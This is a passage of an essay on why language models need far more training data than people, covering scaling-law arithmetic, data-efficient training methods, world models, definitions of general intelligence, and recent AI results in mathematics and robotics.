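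Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to leave out the teenager's earlier life, so he revises the argument to include it. He imagines a general learning algorithm that spends 18 simulated years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, and then practises driving real cars for 30 hours with little instruction. No known algorithm could become a competent driver this way. Byrnes argues that if one could, somebody would already have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

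This is the strongest argument in the debate that prior experience doesn't explain everything, because the machine gets that experience too. Its weakness is that nobody has run the experiment at full scale. The absence of such a car is some evidence, since a company that could build one would make a fortune, but the cost of computing power or the size of the network could also explain why none exists.

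Knoche agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving day and night is 17,500 hours, which is less than a quarter of a teenager's waking life but almost 600 times the teenager's 30 hours of practice. If Knoche is right, the program would have good total efficiency but still not match the teenager's marginal efficiency.

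### What a new skill costs a trained model

Whether trained models learn new skills efficiently depends on how they learn them. Knoche points out that a frontier model can often pick up a new notation from one example in its prompt, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the instructions once. He compares this with a child who hears "zebra" for the first time and learns the word easily because they already know what animals and stripes are.

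Patel finds that a model still needs far more teaching and practice than a person when developers add skills to its weights after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but Patel says AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and marking schemes. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. If evolution or childhood explained the whole gap in learning efficiency, pretraining should have removed it, and models should learn these later skills with little extra training.

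Companies may buy more data than the minimum that would work, especially when they want a model to be reliable for millions of customers. But Patel's evidence suggests that teaching a model by changing its weights is much less efficient than putting examples in its prompt.

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives one possible reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If the only feedback is whether the attempt succeeded, each attempt provides at most 1 bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time, and an average of only 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A hard mathematics problem may take over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and a long software task about a million. The model receives at most about 0.0001 bits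 per token on the mathematics problem and 0.000001 on the software task, compared with about 3 bits per token during most of pretraining.

Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model can learn, that partial marks would provide more information, and that one bit about success may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a careless online comment. The model also generates the tokens itself, so the calculation is better evidence of wasted computation than of how many outside examples a model needs.

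A learner driver might get more from each hour partly by noticing mistakes as they happen. If a teenager received only a pass or fail at the end of each of 20 one-hour lessons, the results would provide at most 20 bits of information. In practice, the teenager notices at once when the car drifts towards the kerb. Sutskever calls this internal sense of how well things are going a value function, and thinks it lets teenagers correct themselves without a teacher. This sense probably depends on both inherited drives, such as fear of a crash, and years of learning what a crash looks like.

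New games allow a more direct comparison of marginal efficiency, because neither people nor models can have practised them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) proposes to measure how many actions a learner needs to solve an environment it has never seen. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead tracked scores over five or ten rounds of 20 text games with odd hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not.

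| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human players | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Five best human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |

The best human players reached higher scores and tried more varied strategies, but the strongest models did better on average and improved at a similar rate. The researchers selected the human players for their high scores, so typical players would probably do worse against the models. The models' weights did not change during the games. Kimi K3, another model in the study, improved by 17 points between early and late rounds when its prompt included complete records of earlier rounds, but by only 0.3 points without them, so a model loses what it learns this way once the records are removed.

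*DiG-bench* (2026) reports a larger human advantage on 70 games that require players to discover the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of them. For each game, at least one person won on the first attempt, although this doesn't show how an average person would do. When Gemini was given the rules but no advice on strategy, it beat 69. Its main difficulty was working out the rules from experience, the part of the task where sample efficiency matters most.

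## Would larger models or different training close the gap?

Geoffrey Hinton used to point out that a brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections but lives for only about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, which gives it 100,000 connections for every second of life. Language models have far fewer parameters and learn from far more data. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. If a connection in the brain is roughly equivalent to a parameter, an adult who has heard or read 200 million tokens has 500,000 parameters per token, ten million times Chinchilla's ratio.

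Larger models learn more from each example, and in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen says that this holds whatever the task. The gap between people and models might then be mostly a matter of size. Patel rejects this explanation in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that the brain has 20 times as many connections as a frontier model has parameters, a difference that one or two more tenfold increases in model size would cover. But by his reckoning, even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data.

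Hinton has drawn a different lesson from the same count. GPT-4 stores far more facts than any person does, and in far fewer connections, so he has suggested that it may have "a much better learning algorithm than us" (quoted by Branwen). But a system could be good at packing many facts into few connections and still be bad at learning a lot from few examples.

### What the scaling law predicts

Patel's claim comes from a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), the team behind Chinchilla, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

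$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited data. $A$ and $B$ set how large these two terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

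Size and data have separate terms, so adding parameters can remove the second term but never touches the third. Patel does not show his calculation, but one can reconstruct it:

1. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget fixes the product of $N$ and $D$.
2. A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for its budget. At that point, making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller changes nothing, which requires $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$.
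3. The size term is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term, and the two together come to $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$.
4. If $N$ becomes infinite, the size term disappears. Let $D'$ be the number of tokens that now gives the same loss as before. Then $B/D'^{\beta} = (1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$.
5. Solving for the saving in data gives

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

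Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.3392 and $\beta$ at 0.2849, so an infinitely large model would need 8.5 times less data than a compute-optimal one. Their fit was flawed because the program searching for the best constants stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 245 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. Their values of 0.3478 and 0.3658 give a factor of 7.1. The factor depends only on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so it is the same for a compute-optimal model of any size.

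Patel's "factor of ~10" is therefore about right, and it is far smaller than the word gap of 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup>. He is also right, within reason, that other constants would not change the nature of the result. If the two exponents are equal, the factor is $2^{1/\beta}$, and $\beta$ would have to fall to about 0.075 for an infinitely large model to account for a gap of 10,000, or to 0.05 for a gap of a million.

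The derivation assumes a compute-optimal model, but most models in use are not compute-optimal. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cost of running a model favours small models trained for a long time. Small size limits these models more than it limits a compute-optimal one, so they have more to gain from growing. The table applies the formula to one of them, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and to a model with 5 trillion parameters (Patel's estimate) and 30 trillion training tokens (LeCun's figure). The last two columns show how many times less data an infinitely large model would need to reach the same loss.

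| Model | Tokens per parameter | Hoffmann's constants | Besiroglu's constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Any compute-optimal model | roughly 20 to 70 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 trillion tokens | 1,875 | 78 | 166 |

Patel's factor of ten is much too low for a small model with long training. An infinitely large version of Llama would need 166 times less data, but that is still 90 billion tokens, 450 times as many as he thinks a person encounters by adulthood. Extra size would help the 5-trillion-parameter frontier model even less. Giving it as many parameters as the brain has connections would cut its data needs by only a factor of two or three.

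### How far to trust the formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A brain-sized network trained on a person's 200 million tokens would have 6,000 times more parameters than the largest of those models and 25 times less data than the smallest of those training sets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms their advice on how to balance model size against data, but it does not test the formula when the two are so far out of balance.

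Making models larger relative to their training data may help even less than the formula predicts. The five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar budgets. A person's ratio, on the count above, is about 0.000002. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain the high losses and left the five runs out of their main fit. The training settings might instead have been wrong for models with so few tokens per parameter.

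The formula also describes only one way of training, in which the model sees nearly all of its text once and the rest of the training setup stays fixed. People, by contrast, hear the same stories many times and go over what they remember. The derivation doesn't limit what a large model could learn from a small amount of text if it were trained differently.

Using loss as the measure is also a problem. Patel asks how much data a model needs to keep the same loss, but people are poor at predicting the next token. Branwen notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to do it better than people, who outperform it at almost everything else. If so, a person with 200 million tokens has not reached a frontier model's loss, and the factor of 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> applies to some other kind of performance, for which nobody has fitted a scaling law. The derivation rules out closing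 the gap by only adding parameters, but it is much weaker evidence against large networks in general.

### Getting more from the same text

The easiest change to training is to repeat the text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the data are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, which makes a small corpus worth up to about four times its size. After that, each further pass helps less.

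*Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, September 2025) examines how well models can learn when computing power is unlimited but text is scarce. The researchers used 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's figure for a human upbringing. With the usual settings, extra passes over the text eventually made the model worse at predicting new text, because it memorized what it had already seen. Extra size had the same effect, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues does not allow for this, because it predicts that a larger model is always better.

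The remedy was an old one. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes it costly for a model to store facts it rarely uses. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 30 times the standard amount. With this change, larger models were better again, and the loss followed

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times the one in the Chinchilla formula. Doubling the model halves the part of the loss that comes from limited size, where the older recipe would remove only a fifth of it. But this also means that size stops mattering early. By this formula, going from 1.4 billion parameters to infinity lowers the loss by less than 0.04. In terms of data, the model with 1.4 billion parameters was worth 2.09 times as much text as the standard recipe, and the infinite one would be worth 2.29 times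 as much. On this point the experiment supports Patel even with a better recipe.

Training an ensemble, a set of models whose outputs are averaged, worked better than training one big model. Each model in the ensemble starts from different random parameters and gets the data in a different order. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the projected limit for a single model of any size. The standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and a projected 5.17 times as much to match unlimited models of unlimited size. The final model does not have to be large, since a single small model trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

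Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted curves to how the loss falls as the amount of text grows. The exponents were between 0.23 and 0.24 for every recipe, so the better recipes seem to save a constant proportion of the data at any scale without changing how fast a model improves with more text. Patel thinks people are on a different scaling curve, whereas these methods move models to a somewhat better version of the curve they are already on.

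The largest measured gain comes from June 2026. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and went over the text hundreds of times. Their method adds three things to an ordinary ensemble:

- The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, rises and falls every two passes. Each time it reaches its low point, the researchers save a copy of the model. The next rise pushes the model away from that solution, so the copies differ and one training run supplies many members of the ensemble.
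- After a warm-up, each copy learns from its predecessor's predictions as well as from the text. These contain more information than the text does, because they show which other words would have been plausible.
- A small amount of text that no copy has seen determines how much weight each copy's predictions receive.

With 960 passes in total, the ensemble matched what a standard open-source recipe would achieve with 12.9 times as much text. The factor was 16 when measured by average accuracy on three sets of questions about science and everyday physics. The two studies use different starting points, so one cannot multiply these gains by Kim's. An ordinary ensemble with heavy regularization (weight decay and similar restraints on memorizing) already reached a factor of 10, so much of the improvement did not require the new method. Going from 256 passes to 960 raised the factor only from 12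 to 12.9.

A 13-fold saving would reduce a 10,000-fold word gap to about 800-fold, and a million-fold gap to 78,000-fold. This assumes that the saving carries over from a small model to the abilities of a frontier model, which no one has shown. The ensemble scored 49% on a set of grade-school science questions, so it was still far from matching an educated adult who has heard or read about as many words.

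Byrnes doubts that repetition belongs in a comparison with people. Someone replaying a memory is mostly not taking in anything new, so replay takes time away from gathering data. The arithmetic supports him for repetition on this scale. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, 960 passes over 100 million tokens would take a person about 6,000 years of waking life. To fit them into an upbringing, the brain would have to replay its memories at least 300 times faster than it heard them, and if it can't, it must learn in some other way. The method is still useful to a company that has run out of text, whether or not people do anything similar.

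### Making extra data

Developers can also use their existing text to generate more. Yang and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They search a corpus for pairs of documents on similar subjects, train a model to write the second document from the first, and run this model over the whole corpus. The new documents keep the subject but change the angle or the style. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, so it misses what can be learned from the differences between two accounts of the same thing.

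Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Compared with repeating the text, adding the new documents improved the models' answers to questions by up to about 60% of what they gained from having 20 times as much real text. Extra text usually helps less as more is added, so matching this improvement would probably take less than 12 times as much real text. The method also needed a separate model, trained on other data, to find the similar pairs.

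Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on data that contains no language. The data came from neural cellular automata, grids of symbols in which a small random network computes each cell's next symbol from its neighbours. Each sequence of grids follows a different hidden rule, which the model has to infer from the earlier grids to predict what comes next. This gives it practice at in-context learning. The researchers kept only sequences that were neither too easy nor too hard to compress. Training on about 160 million tokens of this data before ordinary training lowered perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token) by roughly 6% and made the model learn up to 1.6 times faster. It also worked better than starting with ten times as much ordinary web text.

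If the result held in general, it would lend some support to the idea that a child's experience of a world with regular rules makes language easier to learn, but it has turned out to be fragile. Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2026 and got a gain of 5.4%. They then changed the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. Both models improved, but the one without the automata improved more, which closed the gap between them. For a fixed amount of computing, training on automata never gave a lower loss than training on text. Even when there were only 100 million tokens of text, training on them again was better.

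One of their results does fit the child's situation, since what a child sees doesn't reduce the number of words the child hears. When the automata were added to the text budget instead of using up part of it, they helped models that had 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, which is about what a child hears. This was true even with the better starting numbers, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. The gain was also small, and the models lost their skill with automata once they moved on to language. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve the models' language.

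### Practising in a learned world model

In games, a learner can reduce the real experience it needs by much more if it first learns how the game works and then practises in its own simulation. LeCun wants a world model for this purpose.

Wang and colleagues (2024) built EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a compact model of how a game responds to each action. Before it moves, it samples a few possible actions and simulates where each might lead, focusing on the promising ones. It also revisits old experience with its improved model, so it can learn more from the same play. On a test that allows only 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. Its median score was 1.29 times the human one.

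In Asterix, where players earn points often, the program scored 62,000 and a person scored 8,500. In Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before earning much, the program scored 100 and a person scored about 70,000. A world model helps a program learn more from the experience it has, but it can't supply experience of rooms the program has never entered, whereas people start with good guesses about where to look.

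Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap described in 2025, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned to simulate the game from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, then practised inside the simulation. Finding diamonds in the real game takes thousands of correct decisions in a row, and an earlier system that imitated human players did worse with a hundred times as much data. When only 100 of the 2,500 hours included records of the players' keys and mouse movements, Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it would have learned from complete records. So a system might learn how the world moves mainly from video, and learn the effects of its own actions from a much smaller sample.

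In both cases, the learner needs less real experience because it does more computation on each hour of it. Whether this should count as sample efficiency depends on the purpose. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest, he says, he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. The 100 would matter far more to someone building a robot that breaks when it falls.

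Developers have seldom trained language models with learned simulators. When a model practises programming, running the code takes less compute and is more reliable than predicting the result. That advantage disappears for tasks with slow or expensive feedback, such as driving or running an experiment, which are also the tasks where people's ability to learn from a few attempts is most valuable. Nobody has yet built a learned simulator that covers as many situations as a language model must handle.

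### A huge network on a small library

Branwen thinks closing the gap would take a network as large as the brain, a small amount of varied data, and a style of training that today's developers avoid. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps more than 100 trillion, trained on around 100 million words. Developers would filter the text heavily to remove repetition, then train the network while repeatedly raising the learning rate to very high levels and lowering it again.

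The idea rests on a phenomenon called grokking. A small network trained on arithmetic may memorize every answer in its training set while getting nearly every new problem wrong. If training continues long enough with weight decay, the network sometimes begins to solve new problems too, because it has replaced its memorized answers with a general method. Branwen suspects that ordinary language models stop at a sophisticated form of the first stage. He thinks they find a good solution nearby, built from memorized text and shortcuts, and small training updates never move them away from it. A high learning rate would repeatedly move them away from such solutions, and an enormous network would have many paths to a better one.

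This would account for some odd differences between people and models. A language model can recite a page after reading it once but makes simple mistakes, while people forget most of what they read but generalize well. On Branwen's account, the training that produces the understanding also causes the forgetting. The account would also explain why nobody has found the method by accident, since such a network would seem to be failing for most of its training.

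There is little evidence so far. Branwen considers the work of Kim and colleagues consistent with the idea because it also favours large models, heavy weight decay and many passes over the data. But in those experiments, the benefit of enlarging a single model had almost run out at 1.4 billion parameters. Mandal and colleagues found that a learning rate that rises and falls helped, mainly by producing varied models to average. They reported steady improvement and no sudden jump in understanding. Neither study comes near the proposed conditions. Mandal's models had 18 parameters per token, while a network with 100 trillion parameters trained on 100 million words would have about 750,000.

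Branwen writes that there is essentially no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters, or on this kind of learning rate in large ones. Starting with arithmetic would take less compute. Researchers could set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, train small models with many different schedules, and look for one that makes models improve faster on those problems as training grows, even if they do worse on easy ones. A schedule that helped every model without making it improve faster would not count, since the hypothesis is about the exponent of the scaling law.

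The amount of computation need not rule out a full-scale trial. By the $6ND$ rule, a single pass of a 100-trillion-parameter network over 100 million words takes about a seventh of the computation that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Five hundred passes would take about 70 times as much computation as Chinchilla did, and the parameters alone would fill 100 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Failed attempts would probably be the greater expense, because researchers would have to find the right training schedule by trial and error, and a run that needed more time would be hard to tell from one that was never going to work.

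## What does the gap imply for the route to general intelligence?

Branwen's answer to the gap is an enormous network trained on a small dataset. Other people who accept that machines need far more text than children do draw different conclusions. LeCun thinks researchers should abandon language models. Byrnes thinks there is a much better learning algorithm to discover. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the gap to mean that human-level AI is a long way off. Knoche expects known methods and more computation to be enough, and Patel thinks that inefficient training can still be worthwhile.

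Each of these conclusions needs, in addition to the gap, a usually unstated premise about what general intelligence is or how a machine could reach it.

### Learning from the world

In his Brown slides, LeCun advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. He regards them as a useful technology but an off-ramp on the road to that goal. He points out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and fill a dishwasher at the first attempt, and he credits this to a world model learned by watching and acting. At the end of November 2026 he was still arguing that written data alone can never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

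If LeCun is right about children, learning from the world is one way to become a fast learner. To call language models an off-ramp, he also has to assume that there is no other way, or that language models cannot be part of one. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, don't go that far. They reject the idea of a single best architecture and complain that progress slows when nearly everyone works on the same design. This is a good reason to spend more on alternatives, even if language models have a fair chance of success, but a much weaker reason to tell researchers to abandon language models.

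### A missing algorithm

Byrnes sees the brain as proof that a better algorithm exists, because no known algorithm could learn to drive the way a teenager does, even after a simulated childhood. He also thinks brains differ too much from very large language models for size to explain the difference. For example, people keep learning all their lives, and the fine wiring of the cortex looks nothing like the layers of a transformer, the network design behind language models.

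Byrnes also guesses that human-level AI will need only "one consumer gaming GPU", a graphics chip found in home computers, even for training. This guess doesn't follow from the gap, and he says it rests mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does. The estimate assumes that most of what happens inside a neuron is irrelevant to thinking. Byrnes compares a neuron to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to describe physically but only has to be on or off in a computer.

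The number of connections in the brain is a harder problem for Byrnes. Knoche estimates that there are about 150 trillion and counts each as one parameter. At one byte each, they would fill 150 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming GPU. For Byrnes to be right, a program must be able to do the brain's job with a tiny fraction of that storage.

Knoche thinks that training such a system would take at least a thousand times the computing power of the best consumer chip, because most methods that save data do so by computing more on each example. But he is generalizing from known methods, which are weak evidence about one that nobody has found. The disagreement matters for policy because governments can restrain AI development by controlling large amounts of computing power if training requires a data centre, but not if a gaming computer is enough.

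According to Knoche, Bouchard also thinks that something fundamental is missing, but concludes that human-level AI isn't close because nobody knows how to supply it. Byrnes replied that this sounded compatible with his own view. Both think an algorithm is missing, but Bouchard's conclusion also depends on the problem staying unsolved for a long time, and while the solution is unknown, it is hard to predict whether it will come soon or late. A commenter on Knoche's post observes that no existing system would get there just by being made bigger, so the wait could be long, but that someone could invent one that would at any time and scale it up within a year. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is the precedent, having become a central part of frontier training during 2025.

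### Known methods and more computation

Knoche thinks most of the gap disappears once you account for earlier learning, evolution and brain size. He would combine existing ideas, such as world models, replay of old experience, synthetic data and better reward functions, to close most of what remains.

He doesn't expect much from a better basic learning rule. Nearly all neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts it. The brain probably does something else. Researchers have devised brain-like rules, but these suit noisy cells with access only to local signals, and they have not beaten backpropagation on computer chips. Adam, a standard method for making the adjustments, is still widely used after more than a decade of attempts to replace it.

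Knoche's conclusion depends on these ideas working together in a system that deals with the whole world. So far they have mostly worked in games, small models or single domains. One commenter compares them to the ingredients of the transformer, which were around for some 20 years before anyone combined them.

The measured savings in training text are also too small to close the gap. Better use of the same text has reduced the amount needed by up to 13-fold, and making a compute-optimal model infinitely large would reduce it about tenfold. If the two savings multiplied, they would shrink a 10,000-fold word gap to about 80-fold. They probably overlap, since the 13-fold saving came from a large ensemble. Knoche's argument therefore requires evolution and sensory experience to explain much of the gap, and nobody has measured how much they explain.

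### Training once for billions of sessions

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that poor sample efficiency need not stop AI companies from automating a lot of office work. If training costs $F$ and running the model costs $c$ per session, the average cost over $n$ sessions is

$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

Suppose that training costs $1 billion and the model serves 10 billion sessions. Training then adds 10 cents to the cost of each session, and making training ten times more efficient would save only 9 cents per session. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, because one person can work on only one project at a time.

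The same formula shows that the argument fails for rarely used skills. If it costs $10 million to teach a model a skill that customers use only 1,000 times, training adds $10,000 to the cost of each use. Patel is therefore assuming that most valuable work consists of common tasks. He admits that some jobs, including software engineering, involve unfamiliar problems every day. He would even bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in June 2026, when he was writing.

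Knoche similarly thinks that models could automate work rapidly even if they stayed 100 times less data-efficient than people forever. People would keep their advantage where automation costs more than their wages and where the work changes faster than models can learn it.

### Does general intelligence mean fast learning?

The five writers also disagree about what counts as general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues divide definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into those that require a system to do tasks and those that require it to learn them. OpenAI's definition belongs to the first group, since it describes highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under this definition, the gap matters only through its effect on cost, because a system that can do the work qualifies no matter how much text it needed for training.

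LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to handle new tasks and problems with little or no training. He must mean training on the task itself, because his ten-year-old has had ten years of other experience. By the same standard, the 30 trillion tokens that a language model was trained on earlier don't count against it. His definition concerns how much additional training a new task requires, so the word gap is no objection to language models. He needs to show that they are slow to learn new things after that earlier training.

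Chollet defines intelligence more strictly, as how efficiently a system acquires skills relative to its priors and experience. A system gets less credit for a skill if it had more prior knowledge or experience to draw on, so all of a model's trillions of training tokens count, as do the child's 16,000 waking hours and what evolution provided. The gap matters most under this definition, which is also the hardest to apply because nobody knows how to put all three on one scale.

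Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure learning speed because a list of skills to test would never end. But measuring speed also requires a list of tasks. A model may learn a new notation from one example and make no progress in learning to load a washing machine, so its average speed depends on how much weight each task gets. Goldfeder and colleagues require the tasks to be useful but leave open how to decide which ones are.

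On at least one test, a language model already learns new tasks very well. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, reproduces results from ARC-AGI-3, the collection of unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a new adapter connecting it to the test, and did better than people on 96% of the levels. While playing, it wrote a compact symbolic description of how each environment worked. Its ability to construct a simple world model when it needed one counts against LeCun's objection that a pure language model has no world model to plan with.

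Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for symbolic world models, finds this "extraordinarily vindicating" but doesn't accept it as proof of AGI. He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and he thinks the main uncertainty is how robust the new ability is.

### Must a machine learn as a child does?

A machine can match human ability at a game even if it learns much less efficiently. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in well under a year of play. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, but according to Knoche it learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years.

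Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but programs that beat him are no longer hard to write. They add that systems can surpass people through self-play or large-scale simulation, without imitating them. This undermines any argument that a machine has to learn like a child to reach the same abilities, including the one LeCun makes in his lectures.

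AlphaStar could afford 13,300 years of practice because a computer can run many copies of the game at high speed, and the game itself determines who won. A kitchen offers neither advantage. An inefficient learner should therefore do best where practice is cheap and a computer can check the result, and worst where each attempt takes time and can break a plate. The results of autumn 2026 mostly fit this pattern, and they come from systems with quite different training:

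| Area | System | Main training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Language models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Mostly text, then reinforcement learning on checkable problems |
| Household tasks | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | General training that includes text and images |
| Factory work | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Specialized for robots |
| Driving | Waymo | Specialized, with real and simulated driving |

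### Mathematics

LeCun's Harvard slides from 2024, which counted mathematics among the weaknesses of language models, also contain an argument that these models are "doomed". If each token has a probability $e$ of taking an answer off course, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. LeCun wrote that this could not be fixed without a major redesign. Goldfeder and colleagues repeated the argument in February 2026.

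Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge has since used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If LeCun's formula is applied to lines instead of tokens, the models would need an error rate below one in 25 million lines to have even a 50% chance of getting them all right.

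The formula fails because it assumes mistakes can't be corrected. A model can try again after it detects an error or a proof checker rejects a step. LeCun could reply, with some justification, that adding proof checkers and reinforcement learning was the major redesign he asked for, since these systems do far more than imitate text. But they are still language models, and he advised researchers to give up on both language models and reinforcement learning.

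Another objection in the slides is that a language model cannot really reason because it performs a fixed number of computational steps between input and output. Current models get around this limit by writing out long chains of intermediate steps, so they can use more computation on harder problems.

Before the Riemann proof, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes several in theoretical computer science. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard method of approximation is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient way to do it is known. Another proves that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI proved that the exponent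 of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4.

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 major problems, so it produced a result for roughly one in eleven. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000.

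LeCun had made his concession before these results, crediting AI with proving theorems in his Brown slides from April. Six days after the October release, he told an audience in Seoul that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

That exception is large. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code". Another result solved a quantum computing problem that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. A system that only repeated what people had written would not have found it.

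Patel and Knoche can explain these results most easily. Patel argues that a developer can make up for inefficient learning with enough training, and Knoche expects superhuman programmers to arrive well before agents with lasting memories of their own experience. Byrnes and Bouchard can fairly reply that proving theorems isn't general intelligence. But the results count against the view that research-level reasoning requires learning as efficiently as a person does.

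### Housework and factories

Housework is now one of LeCun's main examples, and it tests his argument more directly. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

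GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But the models got only five dishes into the rack in total over 90 dishwasher episodes, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

LeCun was using the dishwasher as an example in 2024, so this is a clear success for him. The models had five practice episodes, while he says a ten-year-old needs none. A fairer comparison would have the child steer the same robot through its camera, because some of the difficulty may come from the robot's hands. The child would probably still win if Patel is right that a person can learn to operate almost any robot remotely within hours.

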